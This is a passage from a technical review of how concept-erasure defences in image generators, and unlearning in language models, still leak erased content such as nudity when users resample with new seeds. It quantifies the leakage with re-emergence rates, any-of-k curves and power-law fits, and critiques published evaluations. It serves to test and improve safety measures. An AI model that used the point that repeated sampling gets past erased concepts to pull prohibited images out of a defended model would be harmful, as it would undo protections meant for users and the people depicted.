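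By the same calculation, about 675 of EAP's 1,142 leaks came from prompts that passed the fixed-seed test. A developer who blocked every prompt that failed the test would still be left with about 59% of EAP's leaks, 47% of ESD's and 28% of ACE's.

A high re-emergence rate can mean that a defence is unreliable from seed to seed, or that it does not work very well on any seed. FMN has the highest rate of any defence, 55%, which Komaei Koma and colleagues quote in their introduction. It had already failed on 152 of the 200 prompts, leaving 48 for the second round, and it fails so often that most of those were bound to fail eventually. The original model, from which nothing had been erased, has a re-emergence rate of 70%. Its 31 passing prompts had mostly passed by luck.

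The rates also come without error margins. The rates for FMN and the original model depend on few prompts, and 20 images from one prompt are weaker evidence than 20 images from 20 prompts.

### SalUn's low leak rate

SalUn looks like the exception. It leaked on only 2.2% of images, and 1% of new images leaked among the 196 prompts that passed.

But SalUn also had the worst image quality and matched prompts least well. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured prompt matching with a CLIP score, where higher is better, on harmless versions of the Six-CD prompts ("a person" instead of "a nude person"). SalUn scored 0.200, compared with 0.247 for the original model and at least 0.221 for every other defence. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and where lower is better. SalUn's FID was 23.0, compared with 17.8 for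 the original model and at most 18.9 for every other defence.

A model that has become worse at drawing people will also draw fewer recognisable nudes, whatever the seed, which lowers its re-emergence rate. Some of SalUn's apparent robustness across seeds may come from this kind of damage, though how much can't be determined from these scores. ACE seems the better compromise, with a re-emergence rate of 4%, a CLIP score of 0.236 and an FID of 18.5.

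### Is there a "safety illusion"?

Passing a safety test with a fixed seed can give false confidence, which Komaei Koma and colleagues call a "safety illusion". Their results support this warning for individual prompts but generally not for models.

All nine defences leaked in the fixed-seed test, and even SalUn failed on four prompts. ESD leaked on 28 of 200 images, or 14%, which is close to its overall leak rate but slightly too high. The test does not show that the other 172 prompts are safe, because they may leak under a different seed.

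However, people do draw that conclusion, and in those cases the warning is justified. A before-and-after picture in a paper shows one prompt on one seed, but it can lead readers to believe that the defence has dealt with that prompt. A company makes the same mistake when it fixes a reported prompt and then checks the fix with only the reported seed.

The size of the problem depends on the any-of-20 rate, the share of prompts for which at least one of 20 seeds brings back the erased concept. The paper does not report this rate, even in its appendices. It gives all its 20-seed results per image, not per prompt.

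The published figures don show what share of ESD's 172 passing prompts leaked under other seeds. The roughly 240 leaks could have come from as few as 13 prompts that leaked nearly every time, in which case 92% of the passing prompts stayed safe for at least 20 more tries. They could also have come from all 172 prompts, with one or two leaks each, in which case none stayed safe. Komaei Koma and colleagues must have had the label for every image, so they could have calculated the share without generating new images.

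### Newer models and other judges

The appendices repeat the comparison on newer models, again with 200 nudity-test images on one seed and 4,000 on 20. The leak rates were just as stable:

| Model and defence | Fixed seed | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, no defence | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, EAP | 37.5% | 35.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, DUO | 30.0% | 31.1% |
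| FLUX.1 Dev, no defence | 37.5% | 38.9% |
| FLUX.1 Dev, EraseAnything | 24.0% | 25.1% |

The erasure methods DUO and EraseAnything work on these newer architectures. Erasure on FLUX.1 Dev removed only about a third of the leaks, so the problem is not confined to the older Stable Diffusion models. But no re-emergence rates are available for the newer models. A pass on one seed may be stronger or weaker evidence of erasure on FLUX than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the averages don't show which.

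Komaei Koma and colleagues also repeated the Stable Diffusion 1.4 test with NudeNet as the detector and found far fewer leaks. ESD, for example, leaked on 4.5% of images with the fixed seed and 5.3% with 20 seeds. RECELER's result was the closest to a safety illusion for a whole model. It had seven leaks on the fixed seed, a rate of 3.5%, the lowest of the five defences. Over 20 seeds its rate was 6.3%, higher than ESD's and ACE's. When leaks are this rare, a few lucky draws are enough to rank a defence first.

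Finally, five annotators looked at 2,000 images per model, made from 100 nudity prompts with 20 seeds each. They found more nudity than Open-NSFW2 had:

| Defence | Open-NSFW2, 4,000 images | Human annotators, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| UCE | 33.5% | 49.7% |
| EAP | 28.6% | 37.0% |
| RECELER | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| ACE | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ESD | 12.75% | 24.0% |

The human judgments rank the defences in the same order as the automated results, apart from a near-tie between ESD and ACE, but the rates roughly double for ESD, ACE and RECELER. The two sets of results therefore align less closely than Komaei Koma and colleagues say. The annotators saw a different selection of prompts, but this is unlikely to explain much of the increase, because the rate for the original model rose by only five points.

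If the annotators are right, Open-NSFW2 probably missed some leaks on the fixed seed as well. In some cases where nudity seems to return on a new seed, the prompt would then have already produced it on the fixed one. The annotators' results include no separate figure for the fixed seed, so there is no way to tell how often this happened.

### Objects and art styles

The object tests use by far the most seeds, though they are less informative about passing and failing. Komaei Koma and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and generated 500 images of each, using a different seed for each image. An image counted as a leak if the erased object was still the top prediction of the image classifier ResNet-50.

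On average, the original model produced the object in 78.2% of images. After erasure, the average was 2.6% for UCE, 1.2% for ESD, 1.0% for ACE, 0.1% for RECELER and 0.0% for EAP. Some objects still appeared much more often than these averages. UCE produced a garbage truck in 14.8% of images and ACE produced a golf ball in 8.0%, although both methods had rates of 0% for several other objects.

After ESD had erased churches, 13 of the 500 images still showed a church. A test with a single seed would have had a 97% chance of missing the problem. There is no fixed-seed test to compare these results with.

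The description suggests that the 500 images all came from the same prompt. If so, these are the only results in the paper from which an any-of-20 rate, the chance that at least one of 20 seeds produces the erased concept, can be calculated. The unbiased estimator puts this rate at about 96% for UCE's garbage trucks and 42% for ESD's churches, even though ESD produces a church on fewer than 3% of seeds.

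A low classifier score is not always due to the defence. The original model produced a recognisable cassette player in only 15.6% of images, so although every erasure method scored 0.0% on cassette players, they had much less to remove.

The style tests add little about seeds. For each of ten art styles from UnlearnCanvas, Komaei Koma and colleagues evaluated 5,000 images and reported how often a classifier failed to recognise the erased style. ACE and RECELER scored 100% on all ten styles, so the classifier detected no erased styles on the seeds tested. ESD averaged 95.5%, with a low of 84.4% for crayon drawings, which is also an average over prompts and seeds.

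## How leakage grows with the number of seeds

Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD has a leak rate of about 13%, whether a tester uses one seed per prompt or twenty. But the more images a user generates from the same prompt, the more likely they are to have seen a leak. The any-of-$k$ rate measures this growing chance, and how fast it rises depends on how the leaks are spread across the prompts.

### The growth curve

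For $N$ prompts with leak probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, the expected any-of-$k$ rate is

$$U(k)=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k$$

At $k=1$ this is the mean of the $p_i$, so the curve starts at the image-level leak rate. One more seed adds

$$U(k+1)-U(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)^k$$

Each term is the chance that a prompt stays safe on $k$ seeds and then leaks on the next. No term can be negative, so the curve never falls. The terms also shrink (or stay at zero) as $k$ grows, so the curve is steepest at the start and then flattens.

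As the number of seeds $k$ grows, $(1-p_i)^k$ approaches zero for every prompt with $p_i$ above zero and stays at 1 for the rest. The leakage curve therefore levels off at the share of prompts with $p_i$ above zero. No test can measure that share directly, because a prompt that leaks on one seed in a million looks the same as one that never leaks.

The curve also never exceeds the upper limit given earlier, $1-(1-m)^k$, where $m$ is the mean leak probability. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex (upward-bending) function, here $(1-p)^k$, is at least its value at the average $p$. For two or more seeds, the curve reaches the limit only if all prompts have the same $p$.

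Suppose 10 prompts out of 100 leak on 80% of seeds, 30 leak on 10%, and 60 never leak. The image-level rate is 11%, however many seeds the tester uses. The any-of-$k$ rate is about 22% at five seeds and 36% at twenty, and it can never pass 40%. If all 100 prompts leaked on 11% of seeds, the image-level rate would be the same, but the any-of-$k$ rate would be 44% at five seeds and 90% at twenty. A tester therefore cannot work out the any-of-$k$ rate from the image-level rate alone.

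### Five seeds on newer models

Ziv and Sharif published the image-level rate and the any-of-5 rate for five models, which gives two points on each model's curve. They ran their 1,000 nudity prompts with five seeds each and counted an image as unsafe if NudeNet found at least one of five kinds of exposed body part with a confidence of 0.2 or more. The last column of the table shows the upper limit, which is the any-of-5 rate we would expect from the image-level rate if every prompt had the same $p$.

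| Model | Defence | Image-level rate | Any-of-5 rate | Any-of-5 if all prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | None | 24.3% | 52.4% | 75.2% |
| SD3.5 Large | ESD | 8.2% | 26.5% | 34.9% |
| SD3.5 Large | EraseAnything | 14.8% | 41.9% | 55.1% |
| FLUX Dev | None | 25.6% | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| FLUX Dev | ESD | 5.7% | 21.2% | 25.5% |
| FLUX Dev | EraseAnything | 8.2% | 25.5% | 34.7% |
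| SD3.5 Turbo | None | 32.3% | 58.7% | 85.8% |
| SD3.5 Turbo | ESD | 15.0% | 37.0% | 55.7% |
| FLUX SCFM | None | 32.8% | 63.9% | 86.3% |
| FLUX SCFM | ESD | 8.4% | 25.9% | 35.6% |
| FLUX Schnell | None | 23.5% | 51.9% | 73.8% |
| FLUX Schnell | ESD | 17.9% | 43.6% | 62.7% |

Five seeds roughly double the leakage rate when there is no defence. They often triple it when there is one, because a lower starting rate leaves more room to rise. All the rates are well below the limit except ESD's on FLUX Dev, which comes within about four percentage points of it. The prompts clearly differ in how easily they leak, but the seed also matters a great deal, since the two measured columns would be equal if the prompt alone decided the outcome.

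The defences look weaker at five seeds than at one. On SD3.5 Large, ESD cuts the image-level rate by 66% but the any-of-5 rate by only 49%. EraseAnything's reduction on FLUX Dev falls from 68% to 54%. The closed-form edit UCE starts with a smaller reduction, which falls from 24% to 12% on SD3.5 Large. Ziv and Sharif also tested SPEED, a refinement of UCE for erasing several concepts at once. The relative reduction shrinks for all four methods on all five models.

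The reduction shrinks partly because the undefended model's curve is already high, so it has less room to rise than the defended one's. But a defence could avoid this by making some prompts completely safe. If ESD had done that for a random two thirds of the prompts and left the rest alone, its reduction would be 66% at any number of seeds. Instead, ESD seems to make many prompts leak less often without stopping the leaks entirely.

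The gap in percentage points, however, grows. For ESD on SD3.5 Large it is 16 points at one seed and 26 at five, so ESD protects more prompts when a user makes five images than when they make one. A paper could accurately describe the same five-seed results as "a smaller reduction" or as "more prompts protected". Reporting the two any-of-5 rates avoids this ambiguity.

The curve for violence is flatter. Ziv and Sharif used the violent prompts in the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark, with Q16 as the detector. For the undefended FLUX Dev, Q16 flagged 54.6% of images, and 76.9% of prompts produced at least one flagged image across five seeds. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a flagged image, the second figure would be 98%. For SD3.5 Large, the figures were 62.3% and 79.7%, and equally likely prompts would give 99%. The outcome seems to depend more on the prompt here. Some prompts may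 describe scenes that are violent in any composition, while others rarely produce violent images. Q16 may also repeat the same mistake on images from the same prompt, which would flatten the curve too.

All the rates are lower on the milder I2P prompts. Without a defence, FLUX Schnell's rate rises from 4.3% with one seed to 11.3% with five, a factor of 2.6. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a flagged image, it would have risen to 19.8%, a factor of 4.6. A low image-level rate on a mixed set like I2P can therefore still mean that about one prompt in nine produces a flagged image within five tries.

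### Few-step models and shorter runs

SD3.5 Turbo, FLUX SCFM and FLUX Schnell are few-step models, each trained to imitate a slower "teacher" model. SD3.5 Turbo's teacher is SD3.5 Large, and FLUX Schnell's is undisclosed. Ziv and Sharif trained FLUX SCFM themselves from FLUX Dev to get a second pair with a known teacher.

Without a defence, both students leak more than their teachers, but the relative difference shrinks as the number of seeds grows. SD3.5 Turbo's leakage rate is 33% higher than its teacher's at one seed and 12% higher at five. For FLUX SCFM, the figures are 28% and 15%.

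SD3.5 Turbo's leakage may grow more slowly partly because few-step models produce less varied images. If five seeds give similar pictures, the extra four add few new chances of a leak. A safety team that compared only growth might mistake this lack of variety for robustness, although SD3.5 Turbo is less safe than SD3.5 Large at both points.

Erasure is also less effective on the students. With ESD, the any-of-5 rate is 37.0% on SD3.5 Turbo and 26.5% on its teacher. EraseAnything lowers SD3.5 Turbo's any-of-5 rate only from 58.7% to 57.2%.

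Running an ordinary model for fewer steps has a smaller effect:

| Model | Steps | Image-level rate | Any-of-5 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3% | 52.4% |
| SD3.5 Large | 16 | 24.9% | 53.9% |
| FLUX Dev | 50 | 25.6% | 55.7% |
| FLUX Dev | 16 | 28.1% | 58.9% |
| SD3.5 Large with ESD | 28 | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| SD3.5 Large with ESD | 16 | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| FLUX Dev with EraseAnything | 50 | 8.2% | 25.5% |
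| FLUX Dev with EraseAnything | 16 | 10.0% | 30.8% |

All eight figures are higher with fewer steps, but by no more than about five points, and chance alone could explain the smallest differences. In the same table, going from one seed to five adds between 17 and 31 points. On a fixed testing budget, extra seeds would reveal far more leaking prompts in these models than a second step count.

The Stable Diffusion safety checker, the study's other nudity detector, gave much higher rates on the same images, so the height of these curves depends heavily on the detector.

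### From five seeds to twenty

Ziv and Sharif stopped at five seeds. Estimating what would happen at twenty requires an assumption about how $p$ varies between prompts.

A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Depending on the two parameters, most prompts can sit near zero, near one, at both ends or around a middle value. The mean is $a/(a+b)$ and the within-prompt correlation is $1/(a+b+1)$. The expected share of prompts that stay safe on $k$ seeds is a simple product:

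$$1-U(k)=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

Each factor is the probability that a prompt whose first $j$ images were safe gives another safe one. The factors rise towards 1 as $j$ grows, because prompts that often leak drop out early, leaving increasingly safe ones.

The image-level and any-of-5 rates determine the two parameters. For SD3.5 Large without a defence, these rates are 24.3% and 52.4%, which give $a\approx0.43$ and $b\approx1.35$. With ESD, the parameters are $a\approx0.36$ and $b\approx4.07$. Setting $k=20$ in the product gives an any-of-20 rate of about 72% without a defence and 49% with ESD. ESD's relative reduction, which is 66% at one seed and 49% at five, would fall to about 32% at twenty.

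These 20-seed figures are calculated from Ziv and Sharif's published rates, not measured. The two rates are also too few to test the beta distribution, because a curve with two free parameters will fit almost any two points.

Other distributions fit the same two points but imply very different rates at twenty seeds. At one extreme, about 44% of the prompts never leak on the undefended model and the rest all leak on 44% of seeds. The any-of-20 rate is then 56%, hardly more than at five seeds, because nearly every prompt that can leak has already leaked by the fifth seed. At the other extreme, 15% of the prompts always leak and the rest all leak on 11% of seeds, which makes the any-of-20 rate 92%. Every distribution that fits both points gives a rate within this range. For ESD, the range is 37% to 68%.

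The beta estimates of 72% and 49% lie near the middle of these ranges and are reasonable guesses. The extremes are artificial, since real prompts are unlikely to divide neatly into two groups. But the ranges overlap, so the published figures do not show how much of ESD's advantage remains at twenty seeds.

Ziv and Sharif could narrow the ranges without generating more images. They have five labels for every prompt, so they could count how many prompts leaked on exactly $j$ seeds, for each $j$ from zero to five. Those counts give the any-of-$k$ rate for every $k$ up to five, so the beta curve could be checked against three rates it wasn't fitted to.

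Erasure with ESD lowers the fitted within-prompt correlation from about 0.36 to 0.18 on SD3.5 Large and from 0.34 to 0.11 on FLUX Dev. If the beta distribution is roughly right, ESD removes many leaks from the worst prompts and leaves the rest spread more thinly over many prompts, which would make them harder to trace to particular prompts. Without a defence, SD3.5 Turbo has a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.36 for its teacher, which fits the suspicion that Turbo's images vary less.

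### What the re-emergence rate adds

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the correlation can be calculated without assuming a beta distribution. Komaei Koma and colleagues did not publish any-of-$k$ rates, but their re-emergence rate contains the same information as an any-of-2 rate.

If the fixed seed is typical, the re-emergence rate $R$ is close to $m(1-\rho)$, as the chapter on metrics showed. Substituting the image-level leak rate $L$ for $m$ gives $\rho=1-R/L$. For ESD, $L$ is 0.1275 and $R$ is 0.07, so the within-prompt correlation $\rho$ is about 0.45.

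The two rates also give the mean of $p^2$, which is the chance that a random prompt leaks on both of two seeds:

$$\overline{p^2}=L-R(1-L)$$

The bar means an average over prompts, and $R(1-L)$ is the chance that a prompt is safe on the first seed and leaks on the second. For ESD, the result is about 0.066, four times the 0.016 that identical prompts would give.

The published 7% is rounded, and an unrounded value from 6.5% to 7.5% would put the correlation between 0.41 and 0.49. Sampling error widens that range because the test has only 200 prompts.

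A correlation of 0.45 means that ESD's leaks on this model depend about equally on the prompt and the seed. If the prompts' leak probabilities follow a beta distribution with this correlation and the same mean, the missing any-of-20 rate is about 41%, compared with 93% if all prompts were equally likely to leak. Without the beta assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 24% to 78% for the same mean and correlation.

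ACE's image-level rate is almost the same as ESD's, 12.3% against 12.75%, but its re-emergence rate is only 4%, which gives a correlation of about 0.67. ACE's leaks are therefore more concentrated in a few prompts than ESD's, and the beta estimate of its any-of-20 rate is about 27%. If these estimates are close, the two defences will appear about equally safe with one image per prompt, but with twenty seeds, noticeably fewer prompts will leak under ACE. EAP has a correlation of only about 0.12, so most of its prompts carry a similar risk.

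The correlation also depends on the prompts in the test. It is about 0.18 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so ESD appears to raise it on this model, whereas ESD appears to lower it on SD3.5 Large and FLUX Dev. This difference is most likely due to the prompt sets. Six-CD keeps only prompts that produce unsafe images on most seeds, so nearly all of them have a similarly high $p$ without a defence. ESD then suppresses some much better than others. Ziv and Sharif's prompts were not selected this way for these models, and their $p$ varies widely even without a defence. A correlation measured on one prompt set should not be used to extrapolate results from another.

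### Why the safe share falls so slowly

The chance that a single prompt stays safe falls exponentially with the number of seeds, $k$. A prompt that leaks on 8.2% of seeds has about a 50% chance of staying safe across eight seeds and about a 25% chance across sixteen. In a varied set of prompts, the share that stays safe falls much more slowly, often as a power of $k$.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains a puzzling result from tests that give language models many attempts at each task. The negative logarithm of the success rate, averaged over tasks, fell as a power of the number of attempts, even though it fell exponentially on each separate task. Once most tasks have succeeded, this quantity nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved. For images, the equivalent is the share of prompts that have not yet leaked.

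After $k$ seeds, a prompt with $p$ well above $1/k$ has almost certainly leaked, and one with $p$ well below $1/k$ probably hasn't. The safe share is therefore close to the share of prompts with $p$ below about $1/k$. After 100 seeds, most prompts that haven't leaked have $p$ below 1%, and after 1,000 seeds most have $p$ below 0.1%. If the share of prompts with $p$ below a small value $x$ is proportional to $x^c$, the safe share falls in proportion to $k^{-c}$.

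Schaeffer and colleagues proved this for any distribution whose density near zero behaves like $p^{c-1}$. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in $k$ implies a density of that form near zero. For a beta distribution, the exponent $c$ equals the parameter $a$.

In the fits above, $a$ was about 0.43 for SD3.5 Large without a defence and 0.36 with ESD. At large $k$, each doubling of the seeds would then remove about 26% of the remaining safe prompts without a defence and 22% with ESD. Halving the safe share under ESD would take nearly seven times as many seeds. If every prompt had the same $p$ of 8.2%, eight more seeds would halve it.

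Testers therefore have no natural stopping point. Going from 20 seeds to 40 will reveal new leaking prompts, and so will going from 40 to 80. Even after a long run of seeds with few new leaks, the remaining prompts may still leak with other seeds.

The power law does not always hold. Llama 3 8B Instruct, one of the language models in Schaeffer and colleagues' data, failed on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts. It had no group of prompts with tiny $p$, and its safe share fell faster than any power law. The opposite case, which matters more for image systems, occurs when a prompt filter always blocks certain prompts. Their $p$ is then exactly zero, and the curve levels off below 100%. The proofs do not cover this case because they assume a smooth density with no block of prompts at zero.

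Estimating $c$ from a small test is difficult because it depends on the prompts that haven't leaked yet. With five seeds, a prompt that leaks 5% of the time has a 77% chance of producing no leaks. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the per-task counts and treat a count of zero as a rate somewhere below the smallest the test can resolve. On simulated data with a known exponent, this had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic axes. A standard two-parameter distribution fitted their real data poorly because on most models even the easiest tasks had a success rate far below 1, so they had to add a third parameter for the maximum rate. Leak probabilities under a strong defence may have a similar ceiling, which is another reason to treat the 20-seed estimates above with caution.

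### Language models sampled 128 times

The longest published curves for erased knowledge come from text models. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers to each question from language models that were supposed to have forgotten the answers. They then estimated leak@$k$, the expected maximum score over $k$ answers, for $k$ up to 128. In the results below, leak@$k$ equals the any-of-$k$ rate because each answer scores 1 if it implies the forgotten fact and 0 otherwise. The questions come from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and the model is a small version of Llama 3.2.

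| Model | $k=1$ | $k=8$ | $k=32$ | $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing forgotten | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed RULE-GradDiff, which repeatedly samples answers during training and adds any leaking answers to the material the model must forget.

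The curves are still climbing steadily at 128 samples, as they would if many questions had small leak probabilities. Curves for different methods can also cross. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO on a single answer, but by 128 answers it leaks on more questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues say that the ranking of methods stays the same as $k$ changes in almost all of their tests, so this pair appears to be an exception, but it still shows that a ranking at $k=1$ can be wrong for users who keep asking.

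Surprisingly, the retrained model answers 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts, even though it never saw the facts. Lucky guesses probably account for much of this, since a model that tries 128 different answers will sometimes be right. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that knowledge survived the unlearning, and the retrained model's curve is a better baseline than zero. Image tests rarely include one because retraining an image generator without a concept is so expensive.

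To summarise each curve in one number, Reisizadeh and colleagues fit a power law that starts at the first sample:

$$L_k=1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

Here $L_k$ is leak@$k$ and a smaller $\gamma$ means slower growth. For NPO, $\gamma$ is 0.223 and the formula gives 0.73 at $k=128$, close to the measured 0.745. The formula fits LoUK poorly. With $\gamma=0.141$, it gives 0.29 at $k=8$ (0.204 measured) and 0.52 at $k=128$ (0.602 measured). LoUK's curve starts slowly and then speeds up on this scale, so extending the fitted line beyond 128 samples would underestimate the leakage. Schaeffer and colleagues' result guarantees a power law only for large $k$, so it doesn't justify a fit that begins at $k=1$.

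How fast leakage grows also depends on how random the sampling is. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted the model to its few most probable words at each step, leakage hardly grew with $k$, because the answers were nearly the same each time. Strong guidance in an image generator might also slow the growth, since it makes images from different seeds more alike.

### Forecasting rare leaks

A company whose model will make millions of images cannot test at that scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures of language models from much smaller tests. They measured the probability that each query produces a given behaviour, the counterpart of $p$, and used these measurements to predict the highest probability among many more queries.

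The method uses only the ten riskiest queries in the test. It converts each query's probability $p$ to the score $-\log(-\log p)$ and plots the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests the points should lie near a straight line, which the method extends to larger numbers of queries.

With 900 queries, 86% of the forecasts for harmful instructions came within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries did worse. Such a curve can fit typical queries well and still be badly wrong about rare ones. Across all these forecasts, the log-normal method underestimated the worst query's risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

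Jones and colleagues extrapolate to larger numbers of queries, so their forecasts depend on the largest values of $p$. The growth curve for seeds instead extrapolates to more seeds for a fixed set of prompts, which makes the smallest values of $p$ matter most. An image service has to deal with both kinds of growth, because it has many users and each can regenerate images.

The method would also require more computation for images. For most of their forecasts, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a specific text directly from the language model's output, without sampling. An image generator does not output the probability of "a picture that shows nudity", so a tester would have to estimate each $p$ by generating many images. Jones and colleagues tested a similar approach for text, sampling 100 to 500 answers for each of 10,000 queries. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted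 whether the highest probability would exceed one half. At 100 images per prompt, the same test on an image generator would need a million images. Even then, the forecast would hold only if users' prompts resembled those in the test, because Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change.

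## Why some seeds leak and others do not

With a deterministic sampler and fixed settings, the initial noise alone decides whether a given prompt leaks. Each prompt therefore has a leaking set, which contains every noise array that leads to a prohibited picture. The per-prompt leak probability $p$ is the chance that a random draw lands in this set. If $A(x)$ is 1 when the noise $x$ leads to a leak and 0 otherwise, then

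$$p=\int A(x)\,\mathcal{N}(x;0,I)\,dx$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x;0,I)$ is the density of the Gaussian distribution that supplies the noise. Komaei Koma and colleagues use the same integral, with a detector's confidence score in place of the 0 or 1.

An explanation of why leaks depend on the seed has to cover why some initial noise produces a leak, and why erasure reduces the number of seeds that leak but doesn't eliminate them.

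### How noise shapes a picture

At the first step of sampling, the array is almost pure noise and contains very little information about the final picture, so the network predicts a blurry average of the pictures that fit the prompt. The sampler mixes a little of this prediction into the array, and from then on chance patterns in the noise weakly influence the network's predictions. For example, a patch slightly darker than its surroundings may become hair or a shadow. The next prediction strengthens these patterns, so a rough layout forms within a few steps, and the later steps add detail.

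A prompt such as "a woman on a beach" leaves most details of the image unspecified, including the distance, pose and clothing. The noise largely determines these, and some of the possible outcomes are leaks.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues shows how much the early steps affect whether an erased concept appears. They ran the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the first 5 of 50 steps, then had a model with the concept erased finish the picture. With a UCE-edited model, a classifier found the concept in 42.7% of these pictures, compared with 4.4% when the edited model ran all 50 steps. After 5 steps, the unfinished image already held enough of the concept for the edited model to complete it. An unlucky seed might have a similar effect if chance patterns push the erased model's early steps towards the concept, but the experiment didn't test this.

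Researchers working on image quality rather than safety have studied the same dependence on noise. *Noise Projection* (2025) describes how, for the same prompt, different initial noise leads generation along different paths, so some pictures match the prompt and others deviate from it. A common remedy is to generate many candidates and keep the best. *Noise Projection* instead trains a small network to adjust the noise before generation starts. The network takes both the noise and the prompt's embedding as input, because noise that suits one prompt may not suit another.

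Komaei Koma and colleagues cite several studies that drew large batches of noise for a fixed prompt, and conclude that images that match the prompt well often come from small parts of the noise space. When the prompt asks for nudity, an image that matches it well is a leak. So on a model without a defence, the safe seeds are mostly those where the model follows the prompt badly.

It is less clear whether some seeds leak more than others across prompts in general. If they did, the leak rate across a whole prompt set would vary widely between seeds. In the Stable Diffusion 1.4 test, the benchmark's fixed seed gave much the same leak rates as 20 random seeds. This suggests that a leak depends on the combination of prompt and noise, though a single seed is weak evidence. A tester could check by running the same 20 seeds on every prompt and comparing each seed's leak rate.

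### Too few useful updates

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute leaks on some seeds to how erasure methods train. Methods such as ESD train on pictures that the model generates from random noise. If the concept appears in only some of these pictures, only some updates train on it. That share falls during training because erasure makes the concept rarer. If the concept still appears in 5% of pictures late in training, only about 5 of the next 100 updates will use a picture that contains it.

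The original training of an image generator also samples noise at random, but it runs for so long that uneven sampling matters little. Erasure has to be short because every update can damage the model's ability to draw other things. The standard versions of ACE and EAP use 2,000 updates. On this account, some of the noise that leaks receives few useful updates and still leaks afterwards.

Uneven sampling of noise can't explain the leaks in every defence. UCE's edit involves no noise, yet UCE leaked on a third of images in the same paper's main test.

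Training cannot cover the noise space, which has 16,384 dimensions. Even after billions of draws, a new noise array would be far from all the earlier ones. Ordinary training and erasure both work only because what a network learns from one array carries over to others. An update on a harmless picture can also help, because ESD's loss compares noise predictions and can be large even when the finished picture doesn't show the concept. It is therefore more useful to ask how well erasure generalises from the noise it trained on, and a shortage of informative updates could well make it generalise worse.

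The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the training. When Komaei Koma and colleagues gave more weight to noise that still produced the concept, all four erasure methods in their main test leaked less, and ACE needed 500 updates instead of 2,000.

Varying the number of candidate noise arrays per update helps to show how rare the important noise is. When each update used four candidates, weighted by the detector's score, ACE's leaks fell from 491 to 95 in 4,000 images. Picking the top four of 40 candidates lowered the count only a little further, to 55. ESD's leaks fell from 510 with standard training to 238 with four candidates and 185 with the top four of 40.

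Most of the gain therefore came without a wide search. If the important noise made up only 2% of draws, more than 90% of pools of four would contain none of it. These results suggest that standard training wastes many of its updates, but not that the noise it neglects is especially rare. The detector scores also change the size of each update, so the choice of noise may not account for the whole gain.

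### A map of 4,000 noise samples

Komaei Koma and colleagues drew maps to illustrate the idea of leaking regions. They took 4,000 noise arrays and recorded a classifier's confidence that each resulting picture showed the concept. They placed the arrays on a plane with t-SNE, a technique for flattening high-dimensional data that is designed to keep near neighbours together. They coloured the plane by confidence, filling the gaps between arrays with cubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through scattered points. They made one map for the original model, one after standard erasure and one after their own training method. They interpret the areas of high confidence after standard erasure as regions that the training missed.

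The map is weak evidence that such regions exist in the full space, because random noise arrays hardly have near neighbours. The distance between two independent arrays with 16,384 entries is almost always close to

$$\sqrt{2\times 16{,}384}\approx 181$$

and it varies by only about 1 from pair to pair. Among 4,000 arrays, the nearest neighbour of a typical one is still about 178 away. With all the distances so similar, t-SNE has very little structure to preserve, and where an array lands on the plane is close to arbitrary.

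Interpolation makes the problem worse by turning a single high score surrounded by low ones into a smooth hill, and a few high scores that happen to land together into a large one. A simple control would be to shuffle the 4,000 scores among the points and draw the map again. If the shuffled map had similar hills, the original hills would not be evidence that high scores cluster in particular regions.

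The leaking noise may be scattered all over the map rather than grouped in patches, even if a simple rule separates it from the safe noise. For example, if a prompt leaked whenever the centre of the noise array was slightly darker than the edges, the leaking noise would be everything on one side of a flat boundary through the space.

The 4,000 samples can show how often the classifier gives a high score, but a simple count would show that without a map. There are too few samples to find rare leaks reliably. If a prompt leaked on one seed in 10,000, 4,000 random samples would have a 67% chance of containing no leak. Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have missed very rare leaking noise, and they don't claim to have removed the concept in the worst case.

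### Avoiding a concept or removing it

Lu and colleagues look for the cause in what the edited model can still generate. In what they call guidance-based avoidance, erasure interferes with how the prompt steers generation, but the model can still generate the concept if something other than the prompt steers it there. In destruction-based removal, erasure makes images of the concept less likely, so that even a model steered towards the concept produces something else.

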